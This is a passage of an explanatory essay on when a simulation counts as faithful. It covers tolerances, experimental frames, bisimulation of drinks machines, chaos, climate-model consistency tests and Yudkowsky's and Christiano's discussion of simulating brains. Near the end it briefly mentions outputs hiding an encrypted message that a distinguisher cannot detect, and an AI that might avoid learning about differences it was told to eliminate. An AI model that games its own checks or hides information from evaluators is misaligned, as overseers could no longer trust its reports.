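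Reichert says people might mean one of two things by the analogy. The first is that a simulation of consciousness is not consciousness, which is true by definition if "simulation" means a fake. The second is that a simulated brain is not a brain and therefore is not conscious. This assumes the disputed point, that consciousness depends on something the simulation lacks, such as proteins or water. Reichert adds that assuming a detailed enough simulation of a brain must be conscious would be just as circular.

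He also observes that what a computer simulates depends partly on interpretation. A pendulum swinging through a small angle and a weight bouncing on a spring obey the same equation. For example, a pendulum one metre long and a one-kilogram weight on a spring with a stiffness of 9.8 newtons per metre both take about two seconds to go back and forth. One program can simulate either, and nothing inside the computer determines which it is simulating. The computer's physical properties are the same whichever we choose, so we cannot infer them from what we say it simulates.

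Reichert took the calculator example from Chandaria, whose paper with Muñoz Morán and colleagues, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), estimates the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness. The team used different assumptions about which level of description matters for consciousness and different readings of the evidence. Their illustrative results ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn that this spread shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and should not be read as a measured range.

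### Naming the output

Most people who use simulations don't need a theory of minds to decide whether information is enough. They can identify the output they need, then check whether the simulation produces that output or only a description of it.

| User | Output that the purpose consumes | What the simulation delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomer pointing a telescope | The predicted position of Mars | The output |
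| Contractor planning a demolition | The predicted landing places of the debris | The output |
| Contractor on the day | A fallen building | A description |
| Gardener in a drought | Water | A description |
| Shopper with a simulated calculator | The total of the bill | The output |
| Player with a Commodore 64 emulator | A game to play | The output |
| Collector with the same emulator | An original Commodore 64 | A description |

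A simulation can produce the right kind of output and still get it wrong. The contractor's program might predict the wrong street for the debris, for example. She can fix that error by improving the program, but no improvement will make it demolish the building.

The test should cover everything the user connects to the computer. Some digital pianos compute how the strings of a real piano would vibrate. The computation itself is silent, but a loudspeaker turns its output into the real sound a pianist needs. A simulated rainstorm could even wet people if someone connected it to garden sprinklers, but the water would come from the pipes, and the gardener would have to check that there was enough.

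The test is least helpful when people disagree about whether the output is information or a real effect. A traveller who wants to read a Chinese menu needs an English version, and a program that supplies a good one serves her purpose whether or not it understands Chinese. But someone who wants to be understood by whoever answers his letters needs understanding itself. He can easily name that output, but the fact that simulated rain is dry does not settle whether a program can provide it.

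## Choosing which behaviours have to match, and how closely

A harbour pilot may want a tide program that behaves the same as the harbour. To test whether it does, someone has to decide what to measure and how large a difference to accept.

### A set of tests and a tolerance

Let C be a set of tests and e a tolerance. Each test fixes the starting conditions and inputs, and names an output to observe. A simulation S is *behaviourally equivalent* to a target T, relative to C and e, if

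|S(c) − T(c)| ≤ e for every test c in C,

where S(c) and T(c) are the outputs of the simulation and the target in test c. If the output is a yes or a no, the difference is 0 when the answers agree and 1 when they don't.

Suppose the pilot's program is wrong by up to 0.08 metres at ordinary tides, 0.15 metres at the larger spring tides and 0.9 metres in storms. With a tolerance e of 0.1 metres, it is equivalent to the harbour if C contains only ordinary tides, but fails if C also includes spring tides. If the pilot accepts errors of up to 0.2 metres, the program passes for both kinds of tide, but would still fail if C included storms. A simulation must pass every test in C, so adding tests can make the standard stricter but never looser, and the same is true of lowering e.

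We can't say whether a simulation is equivalent to its target until we state C, the set of tests it has to pass. If C is empty, the tide program is equivalent to the harbour, but so is everything else, because there are no tests to fail. Only another harbour would pass if C contained every conceivable test, including physical ones such as whether you can fill a bucket with its water.

The choice of output matters as much as the choice of conditions. Of the two surge models described earlier, only Model A passes if the output is surge height with a tolerance of 0.3 metres, and only Model B passes if the output is the evacuation order with no wrong orders allowed. These results don't conflict, because the tests are different.

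Roza (2005) points out in *Simulation Fidelity Theory and Practice* that we can compare a simulation only with a description of reality, which contains errors of its own. If the harbour's tide gauge is accurate to 5 centimetres, nobody can use it to check a tolerance of 1 centimetre. Roza also argues for several measures of fidelity instead of one. The pilot, for example, might allow an error of 0.1 metres in the height of the water and five minutes in the time of high tide. Assessing fidelity this way takes a great deal of work, and Roza concludes that it is hardly practical without software.

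A tolerance of zero is rarely sensible for measured quantities. Martens and Put (1999), in *A Theory of Structural Model Validity in Simulation*, criticise statistical tests for any difference at all between a model and reality. Every model contains some error, so such a test will reject any model, however small its error, if enough data is collected.

Allowing a tolerance also has a drawback, because small differences can add up. If a fast program stays within 0.1 metres of a slower one, and the slower one stays within 0.1 metres of the harbour, the fast program may be 0.2 metres out. A team that checks each new version of its program only against the previous version could be a metre out after ten versions. Matching within a tolerance is therefore not a mathematical equivalence, which would require that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.

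The definition is also stricter than Parker's adequacy in a context, because it requires success on every test, whereas Parker requires only that users very probably succeed. A user who can tolerate an occasional failure could ask for agreement on 99 tests in 100, as long as C contains easy and hard cases in about the proportions the user will encounter.

### Experimental frames

Engineers cannot write out every test for most simulations, so they describe C with an experimental frame, which states the inputs, outputs and conditions. Zeigler, in *Components of a Theory of Modeling and Simulation*, calls validity "a relationship measured for a context" and notes that the same numerical approximation can be harmless in one frame and unacceptable in another.

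*Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V of Large Scale Complex Simulation* (Zeigler and Sarjoughian, 2002) compares two frames for simulating forest fires. In the first, a fire has already started and the user wants to stop it. The inputs are everything known about the fuel, wind and terrain, and the output is a detailed map of the fire's spread after, say, five hours. In the second, the user wants to prevent damage from future fires by clearing firebreaks. This frame covers a wider area in less detail, with a range of possible lightning strikes, winds, rainfall and temperatures. The output of each run can be as simple as whether the fire reached the houses. The user then ranks the firebreaks by the percentage of runs in which the houses survived.

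A model might put the edge of every fire 300 metres from where it should be and still rank the firebreaks correctly. It would be valid for planning firebreaks but not for directing fire crews, who could end up in the wrong valley.

Zeigler and Sarjoughian say that a model has to *accommodate* a frame before anyone can ask whether it is valid in it. A fire model with no setting for the wind, for example, cannot take the inputs that the fire crew's frame requires, so its accuracy in that frame cannot be assessed. Zeigler and Sarjoughian also observe that a restrictive frame allows less experimentation, which makes it easier to find a valid model for it. This is the earlier point about enlarging C. A reader therefore learns little from a claim of validity without knowing how narrow the frame was.

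### Three grades of validity

Zeigler and Sarjoughian consider a model valid if one cannot distinguish it from the system within the frame, and they define three grades of validity.

*Replicative validity* requires the model and the system to agree, within an acceptable tolerance, in all the experiments that the frame allows. In practice, people test this by checking whether the model reproduces data they already have. They compare pairs of inputs and outputs, and the same input can occur with different outputs. For example, the same wind and lightning strike might lead to a large fire one year and a small one the next, because the forest was drier the first year. A model that can produce both fires matches the record, even if nobody can use it to predict which one will occur this year.

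*Predictive validity* also requires the model to predict behaviour nobody has seen yet. To use it this way, a user must be able to set the model to a state that corresponds to the system's present state. The fire modeller must find out how dry the forest is now and set the model to match, and the model must then predict the fire correctly. An archive of past fires can reproduce the record perfectly, but it has no state to set, so it can't predict anything.

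*Structural validity* requires the model to reproduce, step by step and component by component, how the system gets from one state to the next. If the real fire crossed a road because the wind carried embers over it, the simulated fire must cross it the same way. A model in which the flames spread across the tarmac might predict the right map but would not be structurally valid.

Zeigler and Sarjoughian warn against treating detail as a sign of validity. A model that represents every tree in a forest can still be badly wrong if its trees do not burn as real trees do.

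### Two drinks machines

Nobody could tell from the record of past fires which fire would follow from the forest's present state. Computer scientists have studied a similar gap in systems simple enough to allow exact definitions. Their standard example, a pair of drinks machines, comes from Robin Milner and appears in *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (2026). Both machines take a coin, serve tea or coffee, and then wait for the next coin. The open machine takes the coin and then lets the customer choose. The committed machine silently selects one drink as the coin goes in, and offers only that one.

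A *trace* is a finite sequence of actions that a system can perform. The traces of the open machine include "coin", "coin, tea", "coin, coffee" and "coin, tea, coin". The committed machine has the same traces, because any coin may be followed by either drink. Two systems are *trace equivalent* if they have the same set of traces, as these two machines do.

A customer who wants tea can always get it from the open machine, but the committed machine may take her coin and then offer only coffee. If she refuses coffee, neither she nor the machine can go on, which computer scientists call a deadlock. Noll and Thiemann (2025), in *Concurrency Theory*, make the same point formally by connecting each machine to a customer who only takes coffee. The combination can deadlock with the committed machine, but not with the open one.

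The shop's accountant can ignore all this if she only wants to know whether a machine could ever serve two drinks for one coin. The answer depends only on which sequences are possible, and those are the same for both machines. *A short introduction to process theory* (2016) gives a counter that cannot go above a fixed limit as another case in which only the traces matter.

The customer needs a stricter notion called *bisimulation*, which also depends on when the choices occur. A bisimulation pairs the states of two systems so that, whenever either state in a pair can take an action, the other can take the same action and the resulting states are also paired. Two systems are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation pairs their starting states.

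One can think of bisimilarity as a game played on two machines. A challenger picks either machine and makes it do something, and a defender has to make the other machine do the same. The challenger may switch machines at every turn. The machines are bisimilar if the defender can keep matching the challenger's moves for ever.

With the drinks machines, the challenger wins in two moves. She puts a coin into the committed machine, which can now give only coffee. The defender puts a coin into the open machine, which now offers both drinks. The challenger switches to the open machine and takes tea, and the defender cannot get tea from the committed machine. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* reports a computer-checked proof that the machines are not bisimilar.

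Bisimilar systems are always trace equivalent, because the defender can follow any sequence of actions to the end. Noll and Thiemann prove this, and use an abstract version of the drinks machines to show that trace equivalent systems are not always bisimilar.

Bisimilarity fits the definition with C and e if each test is a statement such as "after every coin, tea and coffee are both possible", the output is true or false, and e is zero. This example is true of the open machine and false of the committed one. Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner proved that two states are bisimilar exactly when the same statements of this kind are true of both, provided that each action can lead from any state to only finitely many others. Trace equivalence uses a smaller set of tests, each stating only that a given sequence of actions is possible.

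*A short introduction to process theory* describes bisimilar systems as ones that no conceivable experiment could distinguish, if the experimenter sees only which actions occur. Some of these experiments require returning a system to an earlier state. For example, to find out whether a vending machine offered both tea and coffee after a particular coin, the experimenter has to take the tea, restore the machine to its state just after the coin, and try for coffee. She can do this with a program by saving its state, but she can't return a forest to its state before a lightning strike, so a comparison with a real target will usually involve fewer tests than bisimulation demands.

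Many useful sets of tests lie between these two. *A Constructive Equivalence between Computation Tree Logic and Failure Trace Testing* (2019) describes two machines that both choose the drink themselves. If a customer bangs on the machine, the persuadable one switches to the other drink, while the stubborn one keeps its original choice. Their traces are the same. For example, both can produce "coin, bang, coffee", the persuadable machine when it first chose tea and the stubborn machine when it first chose coffee.

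A customer who asks for coffee and leaves if she doesn't get it might have the same experiences with either machine. A customer who bangs the machine after a refusal and asks again will always get coffee from the persuadable machine, but not always from the stubborn one. Whether C should include banging depends on whether the customers will bang the machine.

### Equivalence inside a larger program

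Programmers often want to replace one part of a program with a faster part without changing what the program does. They may not know every program that will use the part, so they ask for equivalence in all *contexts*. A context is a program with a hole in it. Two parts are equivalent in all contexts if swapping one for the other in the hole makes no observable difference, whatever the surrounding program. C is then the set of all contexts.

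Even this strict standard depends on what one observes. Noll and Thiemann prove that every context of the programming notation they use preserves trace equivalence. If you replace the open machine in a larger system with the committed machine, the larger system keeps the same traces, but it may have a new deadlock, which a list of traces does not reveal.

Noll and Thiemann show that also recording where a system can stop is not enough. Their example uses machines that each take one coin, serve one drink and shut down. The open version and the committed version can both stop after "coin, tea" or "coin, coffee", and nowhere else, so this test does not distinguish them. If the shop has run out of tea, the open version takes a coin and serves coffee, but the committed version may take a coin, commit to tea and stop without serving anything. The machines were different from the start, but this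 affected where they could stop only once the tea ran out.

The same thing can happen when scientists build a large simulation out of smaller ones. An ocean model may match the real ocean well when its builders feed it recorded winds, because those winds had already responded to the real ocean. Once they connect it to an atmosphere model, its errors change the winds, which then act on the ocean, and tests of the ocean model alone do not cover this feedback.

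Few users need equivalence in all contexts. A programmer who publishes a component for strangers has good reason to want it, but the pilot, who will use the tide program only on the bridge of one ship, has almost no reason to.

### Approximate bisimulation

Under exact bisimulation, two systems either match or they do not. Suppose a machine behaves like the open machine except that, once in a million coins, it offers only coffee. The two machines are not bisimilar, although hardly any customer would notice the difference. For systems that involve chance, approximate versions of bisimulation compare the probabilities of the outcomes. A customer who wants tea gets it with a probability of 1 from the open machine and 0.999999 from the other, so the machines differ by one in a million on that test.

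For systems with measurable outputs, approximate bisimulation pairs states whose outputs differ by at most e. Whatever step either system takes, the other must be able to take a step that leads to another such pair. The tolerance therefore has to hold at every later step.

Whether a simulation can stay within a tolerance depends on what happens to its errors. In a simulation of an unheated room, for example, the simulated and real temperatures both drift towards that of the air outside, so the difference between them shrinks. Suppose it halves every hour, but the program also adds a new error of up to 0.1 degrees each hour. If the difference is 0.2 degrees now, in an hour it will be at most half of that plus 0.1, which is 0.2 degrees again, so the simulation can run for years without exceeding a tolerance of 0.2 degrees.

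Suppose the difference between a simulation and the real system doubles at every step. Even without new errors, a difference of 0.001 degrees grows to more than a degree in ten steps. Differences grow in roughly this way in chaotic systems, so a simulation can't stay within a small tolerance of the real system's exact course for long. People who simulate these systems have to choose other tests, such as comparing long-run averages or training a program to tell simulated records from real ones.

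### Whether the insides must match

None of these standards requires a simulation to have the same internal parts as its target. Computer scientists have a stricter standard, isomorphism, which requires every state and every step of one system to correspond to exactly one in the other. Noll and Thiemann reject it as too demanding. A clock that ticks for ever using a single internal state and a clock that alternates between two states are not isomorphic, although both do nothing but tick. They are bisimilar, and bisimilarity seems the better standard for someone who just needs a clock.

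Even so, a difference in the insides can matter. Martens and Put describe a machine that processes items from a queue. One item arrives every half minute and the machine handles one a minute, so the queue grows. When more than five items are waiting, the machine works four times as fast until the queue is empty. An analyst who watches this regular cycle concludes that a timer speeds the machine up at fixed intervals. His model is wrong about the cause, but it exactly reproduces the machine's speed and the queue's length.

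Martens and Put conclude that a model can be behaviourally valid without being structurally valid. This holds for the tests they describe, in which items always arrive on the same schedule. But if the factory slowed down and an item arrived only every two minutes, the real machine would keep up easily without changing speed, while the simulated one would still speed up whenever its timer went off. The analyst's mistake about how the machine works inside therefore makes the model's behaviour wrong too, and tests that varied the arrivals would expose it.

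They also claim that the analyst's model could remain indistinguishable from the real machine if the items arrived at random, as long as he made the speed-ups random too. This seems mistaken, because the real machine speeds up only when more than five items are waiting. Random speed-ups would often come when the queue was short, and anyone who recorded both the queue and the speed would see the difference.

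They sensibly advise that a forecaster who expects the factory to go on as before can test the model's behaviour alone. Someone who wants to redesign the factory needs the model's structure to be right, because a redesign changes the conditions that produced the old behaviour.

### The dust cloud and the monks' treehouse

If mistakes about the insides show up when someone changes the conditions, we could define simulation in terms of such changes. One system would then simulate another if every change to one corresponds to a change in the other, with corresponding results. Philosophers call a claim about what would have happened under a change a *counterfactual*.

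Counterfactuals seem necessary because a match with what actually happens is too easy to find. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *This seems similar to Boltzmann brains. Do you think it differs?*, describes a cloud of dust drifting in space. Under a contrived enough code, the dust's positions at one moment can represent your brain as you open your mouth to eat an ice cream sandwich, and its positions a moment later can represent your brain as you bite down. The commenter asks whether the dust has simulated you eating the sandwich. If it has, almost anything simulates almost everything, and the word "simulate" is useless.

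Counterfactuals help distinguish a simulation of your brain from dust that happens to match it. If someone had taken the sandwich away, your brain would have done something else, but no corresponding change to the dust would have made it match what your brain did next.

*Monk Treehouse* (2018), an AI Alignment Forum post by the user dranorter, tries to turn this idea into a definition and finds two ways for it to fail. Take a program P written for a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One lists the changes someone could make to P while it runs, such as altering a symbol on the tape, and the simple local changes someone could make to a physical system, such as removing some atoms. The system simulates P if there is a mapping between the two that gets all the counterfactuals right. Dranorter offers this definition as a straw man and concedes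 that a large and complicated enough system might meet it by accident.

The counterexample is an order of monks who live in a gigantic treehouse and devote their lives to computing P by moving heavy stone weights, as on an abacus. Any move could unbalance the treehouse and bring it down, so the monks run a different program on another set of stones on the opposite side. They have proved that the two sets of weights will always balance.

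The monks are plainly computing P, since they set out to do so and do it correctly. Suppose we test the counterfactuals by moving one stone, which corresponds to altering one symbol on the tape. P would have carried on with the altered symbol, but the treehouse falls down, so by the definition the monks are not simulating P.

One could keep the balance by also moving a stone on the other side, but that disturbs the second program, which may then fail to balance the next move. Hidden counterweights would work briefly but could be wrong later. The mapping could also include a structure that props up the tree whenever somebody moves a stone. Every counterfactual would then be correct, but only because the mapping adds something that was not there before.

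Once a mapping may do that, the definition cannot exclude empty air. One could say that a patch of air is computing P, and that altering a symbol corresponds to a computer suddenly appearing in the air and continuing from the altered symbol. The definition therefore excludes the treehouse if the permitted changes are too simple, and includes the air if they are too generous. The post proposes that a physical state should mean the same thing in the counterfactual cases as in the actual one. This excludes the air, but it does not make the definition include the treehouse.

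Even if the treehouse could not fall, we could not simply move a stone, because the monks check their work and would put it back. If we changed their beliefs too, they would find contradictions in their mathematics, lose faith and give up. The post suggests that we might have to find every place where a monk works out the stone's position and change them all together.

Many real computers have memory that stores extra digits and uses them to correct errors. If a stray particle flips one digit, the machine flips it back, much as the monks return the stone. Someone using a naive test would conclude that such a computer is not running its program, because flipping the digit does not change the program's course. Engineers can avoid this mistake because they know how the memory encodes each number and can change all the relevant digits at once. The monks' treehouse is harder to test because an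 outsider does not know where all the checks are.

The treehouse example refutes the claim that a system simulates a program only if it responds correctly to simple local changes. Counterfactuals may still be relevant, because one can ask about other changes. Suppose the monks' theorem covers every starting tape, and someone gives them a different tape before they begin. The treehouse stays up and the monks get the right answer, whereas the dust and the air do not respond to the new tape.

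The example also doesn't refute the definition that uses C and e. Someone who wants to know what P will output can give the monks an input, wait, and read the result off the stones. The tests in C concern only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't matter what would happen if a visitor pushed a stone partway through. But before the test, the user has to fix how she will read the output. Otherwise she could run P on a laptop and then invent a code by which the dust spells out the same answer, and the dust would pass every test even though the laptop had computed the answer.

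If a program takes no input, C contains only one test, and a list of the monks' moves copied down last year would pass it as well as the monks do. That list should satisfy someone who only wants the answer, but comparing outputs is not enough to tell whether anything is computing P at this moment.

The post is about such questions, including how a decision-maker could find copies of its own decision procedure in the world around it, and how the designers of an AI system could tell whether smaller agents would arise inside it. Both require recognising a program inside a physical system without an agreement in advance on where its inputs and outputs are. The post ends with the writer's suspicion that a suitable definition exists, close to the ones they had already seen or tried.

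## Setting a standard when the exact course cannot be reproduced

Weather systems, turbulent rivers and probably brains are chaotic, which means that small errors grow. Nobody can measure their starting state perfectly, so even a perfect simulation could not follow their exact course for long. People who judge these simulations have to decide what kind of difference from the real system they will accept.

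### How a small error grows

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives a simple rule, the logistic map, as a model chaotic system. One version of the rule turns any number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, for example, it gives 0.84 and then 0.5376. Suppose a target follows this rule from 0.300000, and a simulation follows the same rule but starts from 0.300001 because of a measurement error.

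| Step | Target | Simulation | Difference (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.043422 | 0.042968 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.176954 | 0.150514 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.941785 | 0.033125 | 0.9 |

On average, the difference doubles at every step. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference d generally grows to about d × e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, about 0.69 for this rule. The growth stops once the difference is as large as the system's range allows. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately would let the simulation follow the target for only about ten more steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

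The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found this kind of growth in three simplified equations for a fluid heated from below. He concluded that any error in measuring the present state may make an acceptable prediction of the distant future impossible. The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict, because errors in its small features grow fastest and then spread to the large ones. In a talk reprinted in *The Butterfly Effect* (2020), Lorenz estimated that halving the error in observing the finer features, which would be very difficult, would extend useful forecasts by hours or less.

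The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when small changes can have disproportionate effects, improving a model is not guaranteed to bring its course steadily closer to the target's. A modeller can make the equations more realistic and find that the simulated course moves further from the real one. This is a problem for anyone who measures representational accuracy by how well the courses match. A defender of the accuracy view would do better to say that the new equations are closer to the truth, even if the courses match less well.

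### The right statistics or the right range of outcomes

The two sequences in the table soon become unrelated, but they have the same long-run statistics. Sequences from almost any starting value average 0.5 and spend about 20 percent of their steps below 0.1. A simulation can therefore get both figures right even if it is wrong at nearly every step.

Getting the statistics right is enough for some users. An engineer designing storm drains needs to know how often very heavy rain falls, not the dates. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow needs the details, and so do short-range forecasters, who, as Lorenz pointed out, have to predict individual storms. Forecasters can follow the exact course of the weather for a few days. As it becomes uncertain, they run the simulation many times from slightly different starting states and look at the range of outcomes. The standard is then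 that when it rains in 30 runs out of 100, rain should follow about 30 percent of the time.

Some statistics are too easy to match. Shuffling the numbers in the target's sequence would leave their average unchanged, but 0.3 would no longer lead to 0.84. Researchers who train programs to imitate chaotic systems therefore compare several statistics at once. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) lists how often the system is in each state, how strongly it oscillates at each frequency, and its Lyapunov exponents. The shuffled sequence would not match the target on the last two.

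Even a good match on the usual statistics may hold only for some starting states. *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) describes a neural network trained to imitate Lorenz's three equations. The network accurately reproduced the long-run distribution of states, but some runs moved towards a single point and stayed there permanently. The real system has no such point. The network still gave stable forecasts when started close enough to the states the real system normally visits, so whether the fault matters depends on where users start it.

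Errors in the equations themselves are a more general worry. A forecaster who has the right equations but an uncertain starting state may still find the right range of outcomes by running them from many possible starting states. *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2022) argues that even slight differences between a nonlinear model's equations and the target's dynamics compromise the model's ability to support decisions. This seems too strong as a general rule, since weather forecasters have imperfect equations and still give useful probabilities for the next few days. But the argument is a good reason not to infer from a model's success over days that its range of outcomes will be right over decades.

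### A simulated brain and the value of using it

A standard that requires "the right statistics" is incomplete unless it specifies which statistics. In *Faithful simulation*, an article for the explanatory website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) considers an extreme case of this problem. He asks how one could tell an advanced AI to scan a human brain and run a simulation of it that does not turn out insane or psychopathic. The AI, which pursues limited goals that a user gives it, would have to understand what counts as a good enough copy.

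Yudkowsky thinks the brain is almost certainly chaotic, so we cannot require the copy to think the same thoughts as the original. Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of chaos in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, which models about 3.5 million neurons in 34 areas of the cortex. They ran the model twice with the same random numbers, but made one neuron fire an extra time in the second run. Within 50 milliseconds, the pattern of firing had changed in every area. This result comes from a model that replaces the rest of the brain with random input. In living cortex, one extra spike can cause a few dozen more in the neurons it reaches, according to *Clique of Functional Hubs Orchestrates Population Bursts in Developmentally Regulated Neural Networks*.

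Yudkowsky's definition of an adequate simulation ignores the exact course altogether. Let D be the real process, S the simulation, and V the value of what we get from using one or the other. S is adequate if, for whatever we would have used D for,

|E[V(S)] − E[V(D)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and ε is a small tolerance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory wants a copy of a chemist to develop a vaccine worth 100 units. The real chemist would succeed with a probability of 0.70, so her expected value is 70. A copy that succeeds with a probability of 0.69 has an expected value of 69. If the tolerance is 2, it passes, even if its thoughts differ from hers from the first second and it finds a different vaccine. Another copy succeeds with a probability of 0.70 but also has a 1 percent chance of becoming a psychopath who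 does 10,000 units of damage. Its expected value is 70 − 100 = −30, so it fails, although a test of chemistry skill alone would rank it above the first copy.

Parker's account can reach the same verdict, because the probability of success she requires depends on the stakes. Yudkowsky's definition includes the stakes in the calculation, so nobody has to choose a separate threshold for each purpose. But whoever applies the definition must know the value of every possible outcome. To do this for a simulated person, an AI would already need to understand nearly everything people care about in one another.

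### The hope for a simpler standard

Yudkowsky hopes that a simpler notion of faithfulness could replace this definition. He compares this to the hope that an AI could learn to have a low impact more easily than it could learn which impacts are bad. Similarly, someone who tells a cleaner to leave everything on the desk need not explain which papers matter. The cleaner may leave some rubbish behind, but will not throw away a contract.

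The standard for a faithful simulation might require preserving many details of the brain that nobody values, as long as it excludes the changes that would turn the person into a psychopath. But it must allow some simplification, because if the AI had to simulate every quark, the copy would run too slowly to be worth making.

The AI is also restricted in how it may test the copy. If simulated people have experiences, an AI that watched millions of trial brains for ten seconds each might create millions of people and then kill them. Yudkowsky would therefore prefer a standard that the AI can check on small pieces of brain, up to perhaps two interacting cortical columns (small cylinders of tissue that run through the layers of the cortex).

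Yudkowsky argues that even the obvious standard, preserving the brain's function (what its neurons compute, rather than how they compute it), depends on what we value. A brain could be said to compute whether its synapses, the junctions between neurons, have been active an odd or even number of times in total. A simulation with one extra activation would get this wrong, and the only reason nobody minds is that nobody wants to know the answer. Since chaos prevents a simulation from preserving the exact relation between a brain's inputs and outputs, someone has to choose which of the brain's features to keep.

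Some philosophers of biology would answer that an organ's function is whatever effect led natural selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured them because they pump. By this test, counting synapse activations is not a function of the brain, regardless of anyone's values. This answers the odd-or-even example, but the standard is still inadequate. Natural selection did not favour brains for proving theorems, and may not have favoured kindness to distant strangers, yet a copy that lost either might be useless to the people who asked for it.

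Yudkowsky suggests applying the idea of function only to single neurons and synapses. The AI would need a model of how each neuron responds to its inputs, but not an account of which thoughts matter. People would still have to decide which features of a neuron to preserve, but they are more likely to agree about these than about what makes a person sane or good. The plan depends on accurate models of neurons and synapses combining into an accurate simulation of the whole brain.

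### Small errors that all point the same way

Suppose a simulation has a million components, each wrong by 0.0001 of a unit. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of components, so it is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. If every error is in the same direction, the sum is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100.

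A test that checks each component separately, with a tolerance of 0.001, passes every component whether the errors are random or all point the same way. Tightening the tolerance is a poor remedy. If all the errors point the same way, keeping the total below 0.1 requires each component to be accurate to 0.0000001, a thousand times more accurate than is necessary when the errors are random. Testing whether the errors average to zero is more useful.

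Yudkowsky's example is serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. If some simulated synapses release slightly too much and others slightly too little, at random, the differences may be lost in the brain's ordinary variation, but if all of them release slightly too much, the result might be a different personality. He makes the same argument about changes as small as the random jostling of molecules by heat. Each seems negligible, but together they could be significant if they all pushed some larger property of the brain in the same direction.

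The sum is valid only if errors simply add up, which they may not do in a brain. Some processes would counteract a slight excess of serotonin, and others might amplify it. So a small bias could be disastrous even if every component passes its test, but the arithmetic does not show that it would be.

*FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026) describes a related problem in ocean simulation. A team rewrote an existing ocean model to run on graphics processors. They checked every routine against an earlier version of the program and required the simplest ones to agree to about 15 significant figures. An early version of the complete rewrite still leaked fresh water. The fault was in how the routines connected rather than inside any one of them, and it was visible only as a slow drift in the ocean's saltiness over decades. The team found it by looking for totals that should have balanced but didn't.

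The team ran the original program and the repaired one over the years 1958 to 2019 and, because the ocean is chaotic, compared their averages. The two maps of average sea-surface temperature typically differed by 0.004 degrees, while each differed from observations by about 0.61 degrees. The repaired program therefore reproduces the original very closely but does not model the real ocean any better.

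### Asking whether anyone can tell the difference

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, proposed in the comments on Arbital that a simulation is adequate if it is hard to distinguish from the target by its inputs and outputs alone. This standard does not require anyone to list the important features in advance. The judge, or *distinguisher*, should be as capable as whoever built the simulation and able to learn to detect the differences that matter. Researchers already train some neural networks this way, with one network producing imitations while another tries to spot them.

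This removes the immediate difficulty with chaos. The distinguisher receives a record and has to classify it as coming from the simulation or the target. It does not check whether the two systems did the same thing at the same moment. Two real brains that began in almost the same state would also drift apart, so drifting apart is not evidence that either is a simulation.

Yudkowsky called the approach promising but objected that an equally capable distinguisher might always be able to identify the simulation, especially one simple enough to run quickly. For example, a brain simulation might round every voltage to eight digits, and a distinguisher could detect the rounding even if the simulation reproduced the person well. If every simulation that is practical to run fails the test, the test can't separate good simulations from bad ones.

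Christiano agreed that this was a serious problem, but only for some processes. An output that is a single yes or no cannot include telltale details like the rounding. We can extend this to other cases by restricting what the distinguisher sees, for example by showing it the chemist's reports but not her voltages. But whoever restricts the outputs is deciding which differences matter, a choice the test seemed to avoid.

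Christiano also raised the opposite problem, that even a capable distinguisher may fail to detect a poor simulation. In his example, the last digits of a process's output are random, and a simulation replaces them with an encrypted message. The digits still look random to any distinguisher without the key, but anyone who has the key can read the message.

Rare disasters are hard to detect simply because few records contain them. Suppose the copy of the chemist with a 1 percent chance of becoming a psychopath otherwise behaves exactly as she would. A perfect distinguisher that sees one record, equally likely to come from either, will identify the source correctly only 50.5 percent of the time. It would need records of about 300 copies to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one psychopath. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid running many copies, and he worried that tests on small pieces of brain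 would miss differences that accumulate into an 80 percent probability of schizophrenia. He also feared that an AI told to eliminate every difference it knew about might in effect avoid learning about inconvenient ones.

Even so, Yudkowsky thought the problem might be tractable. He considered it very possible that if a reasonably intelligent judge could find no difference in how the columns behaved, the simulated person would be faithful too. The leaking ocean model is a reason for caution, since every part of it had passed its own tests.

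Climate modellers have long used a simple distinguisher, though they compare two versions of a model rather than a model with the Earth. When they move a climate model to a new computer, rounding differences quickly change the simulated weather, and they need to know whether the simulated climate has changed too. They used to run about 400 simulated years and ask a senior scientist to approve the results. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues replaced this with a statistical test in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (2015).

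The ensemble consistency test starts with 151 runs of the trusted version, each simulating one year, with initial temperatures that differ by about one part in a hundred trillion. It combines the yearly global averages of 120 quantities into 50 scores and measures how much each score varies between runs. A new version then gets three runs. It fails if the same three or more scores lie more than two standard deviations from the trusted average in at least two of those runs. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025) explain in *The ensemble consistency test* that combining the quantities helps because heavy rain and a cloudless sky may each be normal but very unusual together.

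Baker and colleagues tried 11 changes that they expected to alter the climate, and the test detected 10. The missed change altered how the model smooths out small-scale motion. This change probably affected extremes, such as very heavy rain, which hardly show up in a yearly global average. A version of the model with this change passed the test but could have badly misled an engineer designing drains. The model also failed the test on three of nine supported set-ups on other computers, where the team had expected no change in climate. All three were close to the threshold, and repeating the test on two of these machines gave a mixture of passes and failures.

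Price-Broncucia and colleagues add that a failure doesn't show which version is right. The new version may differ from the old one because it follows the laws of physics more closely.

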